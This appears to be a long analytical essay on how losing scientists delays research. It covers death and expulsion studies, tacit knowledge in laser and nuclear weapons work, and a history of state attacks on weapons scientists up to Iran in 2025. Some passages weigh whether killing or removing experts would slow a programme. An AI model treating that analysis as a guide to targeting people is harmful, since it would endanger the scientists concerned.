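In the first model, all efforts are equal, but real ones differ greatly. Merton held that others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them, which suggests modelling a genius as several ordinary efforts. Suppose one effort is worth ten ordinary ones and has 19 ordinary rivals. Losing it adds about 66 days to the expected wait at *r* = 0.1, compared with ten days for losing one of 20 equal efforts. If an effort accounts for a share *q* of the total success rate, losing it multiplies the expected wait by 1/(1 − *q*), so the delay becomes very long only when that effort accounts for most of the total.

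The model also assumes that the efforts are independent, although scientists read the same papers and exchange ideas. Losing a scientist whose ideas the others relied on would slow them down too. In a field of 20 equal efforts, a 10 percent fall in the success rate of the remaining 19 would increase the added delay from ten days to about a month. Shared ideas can also make a field look safer than it is, because 20 groups following the same mistaken approach may be little better than one. But if every group is waiting for the same instrument or material, losing one group may cause no delay at all.

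In practice, work accumulates, but a constant success rate implies that a team nine years into a project is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday. The Irvine and Leiden teams finished within a week of each other, so losing either would have delayed the field very little. If one team is nearly done and its only rival has just begun, losing the leading team causes a much longer delay than the formula predicts.

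A loss may also draw newcomers to the problem, as the death of a leading scientist has in some fields. With two efforts at *r* = 0.1, losing one adds five years, but if an equally good newcomer starts after one year, the delay drops to just under six months. The steady-progress formula gives a similar delay, half a year, for someone who supplies half the pace and is replaced after a year. The delay therefore depends heavily on replacement time, especially where there are few rivals.

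## What happens to a field when leading scientists die or are expelled

Economists have tried to measure how well fields recover from real losses, mostly sudden deaths and the mass dismissals in Nazi Germany.

### Sudden deaths as natural experiments

Scientists, like software developers, may leave because the work is going badly, so a decline after they leave may have another cause. A sudden death, such as one in a car accident, largely avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the state of the research. Researchers can therefore treat such deaths as natural experiments, which are events outside their control that let them estimate the effect of losing a scientist.

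Even then, we can't just compare the colleagues' output before and after the death. Output rises and falls over a career, and the total number of papers grows almost every year. Economists therefore look for matched controls, people with similar records whose own collaborator stayed alive, and subtract one change from the other:

effect = (after − before, for those who lost someone) − (after − before, for the controls)

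Suppose the bereaved colleagues go from 10 papers to 9.6 while the controls go from 10 to 10.4. The effect is −0.8 papers, twice the fall we would see without the controls. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount if nobody had died. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups' output was moving in parallel before the death.

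### What collaborators lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied the method to American biomedicine. They began with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They kept only those who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research, and whose deaths colleagues could not have foreseen. That left 112 "superstars", who died at 57 on average.

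These 112 people had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. The researchers matched 96 percent of the coauthors with controls who had worked with a living star and were similar in age, publication record and history of collaboration. They weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal.

By this measure, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2 percent relative to the controls. Part of this drop was papers they would have written with the star. Their output with other people fell by about 5 percent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of recovery afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take a while to use up the star's last ideas and may not feel the loss until they next apply for a grant. As a check, they gave the controls made-up dates of death and found no effect.

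A loss of 8 percent is modest for one person, but the average star had 47 coauthors. Together they lost about as much output as if four of them had stopped publishing, and the field also lost the star's own future work.

Coauthors whose subjects were closest to the star's, judged by the keywords on their papers, lost the most. The estimates imply a fall of about 17 percent for the quarter with the greatest overlap and 6 or 7 percent for the rest, although the size of the gap is uncertain. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seem to have lost more than coauthors of other stars, about 11 percent against 3 percent, but that difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

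Working at the same institution as the star made no difference. The number of joint papers also mattered little, and coauthors with ten or more may have partly made up for the loss by writing more with other people. Coauthors lost nothing if both they and the star had always been in the middle of the author list on their joint papers. The effect was smaller for older coauthors and disappeared among those more than 25 years into their careers.

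Star scientists might help their coauthors by supplying ideas or by getting them money and favours. If they helped only with money, a star's death would mostly redirect the same grants to other researchers, and the field might lose little. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that money explained the coauthors' losses. Coauthors' output did not fall more when the star had ties to the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, or had held unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors lost a source of ideas, but they can't rule out other kinds of influence, such as influence over journal editors.

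These results cover only people who had worked with the star scientist. They don't show whether research on the star's subjects declined, since other scientists may have started working on them.

### Newcomers after a star's death

Two members of the same team later studied the fields themselves. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), whose title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, examines the subfields of 452 elite life scientists who died while still active. About half died after a long illness and 41 percent died suddenly, and the main results hold for each group separately.

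The procedure and figures here come from the working-paper version, last revised in 2018. The researchers took each paper the star published as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before death. A PubMed algorithm then listed other articles on the same subject, regardless of who had cited or worked with whom, and each list counted as a subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 12 such papers, and one of them, on how yeast forms spores, yielded a subfield of 72 other articles.

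This gave 3,076 subfields for the 452 stars. The controls were 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by living stars. These papers appeared in the same journals and years and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

After a star died, articles by former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The star's own papers count in neither figure. The rise outweighs the fall, because coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the articles to begin with:

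0.89 × 8.6 − 0.11 × 20.7 ≈ +5.4 percent

The direct estimate of the total change is a 5.2 percent rise, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Both effects grew over the following years.

The increase was largest among the most highly cited articles, while the number of little-cited articles stayed the same or fell slightly. Most of the extra authors were already scientists but new to the subfield. They worked on its central subjects but drew on newer research and on work from outside the subfield, and mostly did not cite the star. Their articles did not overturn ideas already accepted in the subfield.

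Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they preferred not to challenge a leading scientist. Nearly all the new entry took place in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star. Few of the stars seem to have been in a position to keep rivals out through power over money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on NIH review panels, and another three had edited journals.

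Some subfields remained hard to enter even after the star died. Fewer outsiders entered where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas and techniques, where they mostly collaborated with one another, or where the star's old collaborators had influence over grants and journals. This evidence is weaker than the main result, which relies on the largely random timing of stars' deaths. Subfields did not become close-knit at random, and the researchers treat these patterns as correlations.

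The study is discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow a field by removing its leaders, since removing a leader may also remove an obstacle to progress. It does not show that a leader's death speeds up science as a whole. The subfields are tiny and the newcomers had been working on something else, so the gain in one subfield may have come with an uncounted loss in another. The researchers think it unlikely that star scientists hold science back overall, and they warn against applying the result to subjects with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or high-energy physics, where they are enormous.

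### Inventors and their teams

Most people who work on a technology are not stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors by linking American patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched inventors.

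Eight years after the death, the survivors were producing 15 percent fewer citation-weighted patents than they otherwise would have, and earning 4 percent less, or about $7,000 a year. The records do not give the cause of death, so survivors may have expected some of the deaths, but the results were similar when the researchers left out people who had claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

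Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, meaning skills and experience that are useful only within a particular partnership. Survivors lost more if the partnership had lasted longer, had been active more recently or had produced a larger share of their patents. Survivors' patents fell by an average of about 9 percent in the years after the death, but by only about 3 percent excluding patents with the dead partner, so most of the loss was joint inventions that were never made. The researchers also found that a partnership becomes more valuable with experience, so a survivor can't restore that value just by finding an equally talented partner.

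The damage was confined to these partnerships. Other inventors at the same firm became slightly more productive, perhaps because promotions and resources became available. Inventors who had worked with the survivors, but never with the person who died, were unaffected. This is roughly what one would expect if firms can replace most individual inventors but those inventors' closest partners can't.

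The closeness of the partnership mattered a great deal for inventors but hardly at all for the coauthors of star scientists. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that what lesser colleagues gain from a star may not depend on how much they work together. That fits the keyword results, since a scientist can take up a star's ideas after one joint paper, but two inventors can't patent anything together after one of them has died. The loss among inventors was also much larger when the one who died had been in the top 2 percent by citations.

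### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, or about 15 percent. Losses ranged from none to more than half of a department's staff, and the economist Fabian Waldinger has used these differences in a series of studies on the effects of losing scientists.

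*Quality matters* (Waldinger 2010) followed 690 students who took doctorates in mathematics at 33 German departments between 1923 and 1938. In 1933 and 1934, the departments dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18 percent, who had produced 47 percent of the output when weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17. Asked by the minister of education how mathematics was faring there without its Jews, David Hilbert is said to have answered, "There is really none any more."

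Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often later papers cited its professors' work, and used the dismissals to estimate how quality affected students. An increase of one standard deviation in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. These effects are large, since only 24 percent of all the students published in a top journal and 19 percent became full professors. The same increase added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of 11.

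The loss of a department's best professors harmed its students to a similar degree. The effect on the field comes late, when those students would have been doing their own best work, and studies that follow established coauthors don't measure it.

Colleagues in the same department fared better than the students. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2011) covers all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who stayed were no less productive after their departments dismissed others, even very eminent ones. But Waldinger estimated in his doctoral thesis, *Education and Mobility* (2008), that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

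These departments also had their buildings bombed during the Second World War, so the effects of losing people and losing buildings could be compared. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) found that a 10 percent loss of human capital (scientists and their skills) reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. A 10 percent loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered.

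Output stayed low even though the remaining scientists were as productive as before. To explain this, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, point to a fall in the quality of these departments' later hires. Good scientists presumably recognise and attract other good scientists. Replacement time then depends on who is left to do the hiring and who is willing to come, and a department can fill every vacancy without regaining its former quality.

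Buildings and equipment may matter more today. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a large and lasting fall in output. Many fields now rely on far more expensive equipment than in the 1940s, so the German comparison probably understates how much such losses would matter to them.

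### Where the expelled scientists went

Scientists who are expelled, unlike those who die, can often continue their work in another country. Aid organisations formed in Britain and the United States within months of Germany's 1933 civil service law. In 1936, an organisation founded by dismissed scholars published a list of about 1,650 displaced colleagues to help them find posts abroad. The United States eventually took in more of the dismissed mathematicians than any other country.

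Moser and colleagues traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The universities dismissed 93 of them between 1933 and 1941. Of these, 26 later worked in the United States and another 26 in Britain. In all, more than 80 of the 93 found professional work abroad.

To see what the United States gained, the researchers compared two groups of technology classes, the categories into which the US patent office sorts inventions. The émigrés held patents in 60 classes. In another 106, other German chemists held patents but the émigrés did not. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

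The émigrés might have moved into areas that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers made a second estimate from the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with exile in mind. This estimate was a rise of 71 percent, which suggests that the émigrés had, if anything, ended up in less promising areas. Antisemitism may help explain why. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. However, the estimated effect shrank noticeably when the researchers allowed each class to continue its earlier trend, so we should be more confident in its direction than in its size.

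Most of the increase came from newcomers, as it did after the deaths of American stars. Inventors already working in the émigrés' classes did not become more productive. Other Americans entered those classes, and most had never before held a patent in any of the 166. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, so the émigrés' knowledge took years to have its full effect.

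Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians in fields where Soviet émigrés to the United States were active with those in other fields. According to Moser and colleagues' summary, Americans in the émigrés' fields published less after the Soviets arrived, possibly because the two groups were competing for journal space and other resources that could not expand quickly.

These two studies conflict less than they appear to. Borjas and Doran followed people who were already in the field, and in chemistry that group did not gain either. Moser and colleagues also counted new entrants, who produced the increase. Mathematicians compete for a limited number of journal pages, but there is no limit on the number of patents, so newcomers to chemistry did not need to push anybody out. American mathematics may have gained from the émigrés' own work even if many of its members lost.

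A government that drives out its scientists can strengthen its rivals. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe all left Nazi Germany and became central figures in the Manhattan Project. Anyone who wants to slow a technology worldwide has to consider whether expelled scientists would advance it more in their new country than in their old one.

### From lost papers to lost time

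The studies agree most that the harm falls on collaborators. Scientists and inventors who lose a collaborator produce between 5 and 17 percent less, across biomedicine, patents, physics and chemistry. Colleagues who shared only a department or firm with the lost scientist or inventor showed no drop in output in either of the two studies that examined them.

Biomedical subfields made up the missing articles within about five years of a leading scientist's death, but German departments that lost scientists to Nazi expulsions stayed weaker in the long run. One reason may be that anyone can enter a subfield by writing a paper, while a department has to hire. A single death also leaves nearly all the possible successors in place, whereas the Nazis removed almost a fifth of the country's mathematics professors at once and barred others on the same grounds from replacing them. A secret weapons programme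 is probably more like a department than a subfield, since outsiders can't join it by publishing, and it can recruit only if the state still has suitable scientists.

These studies measured papers, patents, citations, earnings and careers. None measured when a technology arrived, and it is hard to estimate a delay from the measures they used.

The steady-progress formula gives a rough estimate of the delay, if we take output as a measure of progress. Suppose a star's coauthors supply a tenth of a field's progress, their output falls permanently by 8 percent, and nobody else does more to compensate. The field then slows by 0.8 percent, and a goal that was ten years away arrives about a month late. Losing the star's own work would lengthen the delay, and newcomers would shorten or even reverse it.

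These results are also averages over large groups. The elite from which Azoulay and colleagues drew their 112 stars had more than 10,000 members, and few of them can have been indispensable. If one death in a hundred set a field back by several years, the average would barely change. So the studies are good evidence that losing a typical leading scientist does not stop a field, but much weaker evidence that there is no scientist whose loss would.

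The Manhattan Project is the most plausible case of the expulsion of scientists changing when a technology arrived, but patent data can't measure that effect. Moser and colleagues studied chemists because chemists patent their inventions, whereas the émigré physicists' work was often classified and rarely patented.

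## Knowledge that is not written down, and how teams keep it

When a scientist dies, collaborators suffer most, probably in part because the scientist knew things nobody had written down. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most riders could not explain how they do it and children don't learn it from instructions. If a project relies on such skill, its records won't be enough to replace the people who had it.

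The physical chemist Michael Polanyi first put forward the idea of tacit knowledge. He was mainly interested in what a person understands without being able to say it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads from one laboratory to another, and his work is more useful for understanding what a team loses when someone leaves.

### The laser study

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique had come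 from.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the twelve transfers Collins traced, someone had gone to work at the other laboratory. Scientists twice tried to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

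Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that one cause of failure was the lead between two components, which had to be short. People who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held a heavy component close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, and the longer lead stopped the laser from working.

Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory told others the exact mathematical shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British group found impossibly difficult. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation would have saved the struggling group about six months and £2,000.

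He warned that the case was probably extreme, because the field was so new that few of the scientists could have learned the necessary skills as students. Tacit knowledge also gave the Canadians only a short lead. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind them in building a more advanced version, so losing the Canadian team would probably have delayed that version very little.

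Other skills have taken much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat them, and succeeded only after a Glasgow group had visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team had visited Glasgow. The Russians hung the crystal from a greased silk thread, using a technique they could not fully describe.

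*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words or symbols. Whether knowledge can be written down matters when somebody leaves a team. Once a team knows that a lead must be short, it can write that down, but to keep a skill like hanging the crystal, it needs someone who has practised with an expert.

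### Could the skill of making nuclear weapons die out?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented is only partly true. The physics would survive in textbooks, but if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the work. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote of designers who die without successors that "their knowledge dies with them". MacKenzie's book version of the argument, in *Knowing Machines*, suggests that this loss might require a gap of about two generations.

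The first plan for the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, because the physicists thought that designing the bomb would be fairly easy once they had the fissile material. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical engineering, and it was so varied that no individual or small group could have done it.

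The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. The designers said that computer models were only approximations, and that designers relied on judgment built up over years of work and testing. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Estimates of the number of experienced American designers in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

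Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from tests. But MacKenzie notes that the few who favoured one did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models. A more serious limitation is that most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may demand less judgment.

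The United States suspended nuclear testing for three years from 1958, which provides some evidence of what happens when practice stops. Some senior staff left towards the end of that period. People came to trust their calculations more, even though they had less evidence to go on, and one interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

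One objection is that a lost skill would be easier to rebuild than it was to invent, because everyone would know that the goal was reachable. MacKenzie accepts that this helps. Later programmes could commit themselves fully and explore fewer approaches at once. But the dates in his chronology give the objection only partial support:

| Country | Years from start of programme to first atomic test | Years from that test to first hydrogen bomb test |
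|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 9 | 3 |

All the later atomic programmes took longer than the American one, even though the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs and Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. Three of the four later countries were faster than the United States with the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie infers that tacit knowledge may matter most for the first step.

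These dates are a poor measure of how hard the design work was, because each country also had to produce the material, and the countries differed in funding and urgency. MacKenzie concedes that the later countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if the skill could spread only through personal contact.

The argument also requires a complete stop that lasts long enough for the last experienced people to retire or die. It gives little support to the idea that removing a few experts would stop a working programme, because their colleagues and apprentices would remain. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

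### How organisations keep knowledge when people leave

Apprenticeship is the main way to pass on skills that nobody can write down. In the American laboratories, junior designers learned by working alongside senior ones. If a newcomer needs five years to become useful, an apprentice with four years of training can replace an expert one year after the expert leaves, while someone recruited after the departure will need all five and may have nobody to learn from. Replacement time therefore depends largely on the training the organisation did before the loss.

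**Overlapping roles** mean that more than one person can do each job, which is how a software team raises its truck factor. Suppose each member of staff has an independent chance *p* of leaving, and *m* people can do a particular job. The chance that the job loses all of them is

*p*^*m*

If each employee has a 20 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance of losing everyone who can do a particular job is 20 percent when one person can do it, 4 percent when two can and 0.8 percent when three can. The risk is higher when people with the same skill are likely to leave together, for instance because they are all close to retirement.

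Peer review gave the American laboratories some overlap in knowledge, since senior colleagues examined every design closely before it went into production. MacKenzie's interviewees described their judgment as partly shared. Collins also came to think that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to groups. According to Taber's review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he located it in society instead of in individual minds. A group can keep this kind of knowledge when it loses a member. But even a large group can have gaps. The British veterans of Los Alamos had been spread across its divisions, and there were still parts of the work that none of them had done.

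Records save successors from repeating mistakes, but they help most when the reader already has some of the skill. The British veterans who wrote a manual from memory could list what the finished product needed, but they knew much less about how to make it. Scientists at one American university worked from an unusually detailed article about the gas laser, with scale drawings and part numbers, but they still began by telephoning the people who had written it.

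**Retained equipment** lets people check whether they have learned a skill, for example by seeing whether they can get a laser to work. Equipment is much less useful without experienced staff. Before 1991, Iraq bought much of what its nuclear programme needed from foreign companies, but a lack of skilled people held the programme back. Old equipment also becomes harder to maintain as suppliers close or stop making parts.

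**Outside hiring** works best when related industries use similar skills. Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling tiny samples. When scientists in the Soviet atomic project struggled with mass production, the government made an experienced mechanical engineer deputy to the project's scientific leader. An organisation can hire replacements only if suitable people exist and are willing to come, and German universities had difficulty finding them after 1933.

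### What secrecy does to a team's memory

All these methods spread knowledge to more people or keep things that a spy could find, so a manager who fears leaks has reason to do the opposite. Under a strict division of work, each person learns only one part, so colleagues can't cover for one another and apprentices never see how the parts fit together, which only a few people at the top understand. Written records help preserve knowledge but can also be stolen, and managers can't openly recruit for a job they can't describe.

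Collins saw a mild version of this among the laser laboratories, which were competing for grants and prestige. None reported being refused a visit to another laboratory, but hosts sometimes showed only part of their equipment or answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors often did not know which questions to ask, so hosts could withhold important details this way.

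Governments go much further to withhold knowledge. The United States ended its nuclear collaboration with Britain in 1946. The British had left their written records at Los Alamos, so they had to repeat experiments that some of them had helped with during the war. China's weapons scientists remembered the Soviet designers sent to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

A secret programme can protect itself against some of these losses. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* describes meetings in 2003 at which the leaders of Iran's nuclear weapons effort planned to scale it down and conceal it better. They also discussed documenting past work, keeping good staff and moving some of the research into the open, where it would look like ordinary science. Universities could then train people for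 the secret work.

### Can anyone destroy knowledge?

The same study argues that knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed". Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the Institute for Science and International Security thinks it likely that full knowledge of how the parts of the programme fitted together existed only "in the heads of a few". The institute accepts that Iran coped with earlier losses but expects recovery to take longer this time, partly because Israel also destroyed records and facilities and threatened other scientists. This argument is stronger than one about people alone, since a team that loses its experts would normally fall back on its records, equipment and new recruits.

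Agahi (2026) takes the opposite view in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, published in October by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Agahi argues that killing experts may slow technical work for a while but leaves in place the scientific system that produced them and the knowledge they had passed on. Agahi points out that Iran's parliament ordered an expansion of uranium enrichment after the killing of a leading scientist in 2020. This shows that the killing did not weaken Iran's political will, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone had replaced the scientist's knowledge of the programme as a whole.

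Both sides expect a delay but disagree about how long it will last. That depends on whether the people who understood the whole programme had taught anyone else. Ten of the eleven scientists on Israel's published list had held university posts, and their average age was 60, so they had plenty of time to train successors, though they could have taught nuclear physics to many students without telling any of them how the secret project fit together.

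Most of the public evidence consists of statements by people with a stake in the answer. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said in December that the dead professors' students were now working as engineers, according to Kondratyeva's *Military Strikes Cannot Destroy Iran's Atomic Industry* (2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti. The former senior security officials in Ynetnews' *There's no single component* (2026) also believe that Iran still has the expertise to rebuild. The institute quotes the president of a university that lost five scientists as saying that others could fill their places but that it would take time. His remark may be the most telling, because an Iranian official had every reason to play down the loss.

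Better evidence would come from the work itself. It would support Agahi if the survivors carried on from where the programme had stopped, and the institute if they had to repeat old experiments or solve the same problems again. The fairest test would compare how long a task took before and after the deaths, using one that needed several specialities but none of the destroyed facilities or records. Personnel records could also show whether any survivors had worked on more than one part of the programme.

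If Iran quickly built a weapon, the institute's claim would look very weak. If it didn't, we would learn much less, because Iran might lack the facilities or might have decided against building one. The answer may not become public for decades. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union his description of the American bomb in 1945, and in 1993 Soviet scientists first published an authoritative account of what they had received.

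## State attacks on weapons scientists from 1943 to 2026

States have attacked foreign weapons scientists since the Second World War. These attacks are weaker evidence about key-person dependence than sudden deaths, because the attackers chose their victims and usually took other action against the programme at the same time. But they show what happened when governments tried to slow a programme this way.

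*The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, published in June 2025 by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, counts nearly 100 cases of states targeting nuclear scientists between 1944 and 2025. The total includes captures, threats and injuries, so it is much higher than the number of killings. Between them, at least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have carried out others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

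Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to destroy one by itself, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more. Several of the targeted programmes did end, but in each case there were other causes.

### Germany's rockets and the bomb it wasn't building

By the summer of 1943, British intelligence knew that Germany was developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, and the government feared a bombardment of London. On the night of 17 August, nearly 600 bombers attacked the site. One of the main targets was the housing estate where the scientists and engineers lived, because the planners wanted to kill the staff as well as wreck the workshops.

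The raid killed two senior engineers, but the programme's leaders, Walter Dornberger and Wernher von Braun, survived. Most of the several hundred dead were foreign labourers in a nearby camp that the bombers hit by mistake. Historians usually put the delay at about two months. Germany moved production underground, where concentration camp prisoners built the rockets, and began firing them at Paris and London in September 1944. Nobody can tell how much of the delay came from losing the two engineers and how much from the damage and the move.

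Manhattan Project physicists worried more about a German atomic bomb, and about Werner Heisenberg in particular. American and British officials at first ignored the 1942 proposal to kidnap him. According to Tobey, who relies on Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*, they changed their minds because of a sketch that Heisenberg had given Niels Bohr in 1941. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark with it in 1943 and told General Groves that it showed a weapon, though it most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer gave a formal assurance that the sketch did not depict a workable bomb, but Groves decided to act anyway.

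By February 1944, the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, was planning to abduct Heisenberg. The kidnappers were to kill him if the Germans were about to catch them. The agency dropped the plan before it could find him. When it later learned that he would visit Zurich in December, it sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear him lecture. Berg had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close, and apparently had to make that judgement alone. He heard nothing alarming. At a dinner later that week, Heisenberg lamented that Germany was going to lose the war, and American interest in killing him ended.

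Oppenheimer had written in 1944 that Heisenberg's position in German physics was "essentially unique", and that anyone running a bomb project in Germany would make desperate efforts to recruit him. He may have been right about Heisenberg's standing, but Germany had no serious bomb project. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. The remaining work was mostly reactor research, divided among rival groups, and Heisenberg's own group never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Heisenberg was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima, and at first he refused to believe it.

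Killing Heisenberg in Zurich would therefore hardly have delayed a German bomb. Hans Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping idea may have made some sense in 1942, but that by 1944 "we knew pretty well that not much was going on". The agency sent Berg to Zurich at the end of that year. Later attackers have rarely known their targets as well as the Americans knew Heisenberg.

As Germany collapsed, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union raced to capture its scientists. Jordan and Whitlark include these captures in their data, although the captors wanted to use the scientists' knowledge as well as deny it to Hitler. Many of the Peenemünde engineers later built missiles for the United States or the Soviet Union, and a few later worked in Egypt.

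### Egypt, Iraq and Gerald Bull

In July 1962, Egypt displayed rockets that it said could reach targets throughout Israel. German engineers were helping to build them, and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, feared that the rockets would carry chemical or radioactive material. The historians Black and Morris attribute two attacks on people to Mossad: the killing of Heinz Krug that year, and an attempt to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on the German V-2. Other attacks killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory in November 1962.

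The campaign became a public embarrassment in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and an accomplice for threatening the daughter of one of the engineers. Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, resigned soon afterwards, and his successor thought Harel had exaggerated the danger. Over the next few years, most of the Germans went home, many to better jobs that West German officials had helped arrange. The rockets never had a working guidance system and played no part in the 1967 war.

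Of all these cases, Egypt's programme probably depended most on people it could not replace, since it had hired them abroad because it had few rocket engineers of its own. Fear surely helped drive some of them away, but so did the job offers. Egypt was also short of money, and the engineers had not solved the guidance problem before the attacks began.

Israel feared that a research reactor France was building near Baghdad would produce material for an Iraqi bomb. In April 1979, saboteurs in France damaged parts made for the reactor. On 14 June 1980, somebody killed Yahia El-Meshad, the Egyptian scientist who led Iraq's nuclear programme, during a visit to Paris. The police never identified the killer. That year, according to Jordan and Whitlark, Mossad allegedly attacked the home and company of an Italian engineer as a warning to Europeans working for Iraq.

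Work on the reactor continued, and Israel bombed it in June 1981, so the Israeli government evidently did not think the earlier attacks had been enough. Iraq then turned to a secret, much larger effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the full extent of this effort only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the war and the inspections ended it.

Gerald Bull, a Canadian expert in long-range artillery, was building an enormous gun for Iraq and had reportedly also advised Iran. An unknown attacker killed him in Brussels in March 1990. Tobey reports that the police ruled out robbery because $20,000 was still in Bull's pocket. Suspicion fell mainly on Israel, which was within the gun's intended range, but no court has established who was responsible.

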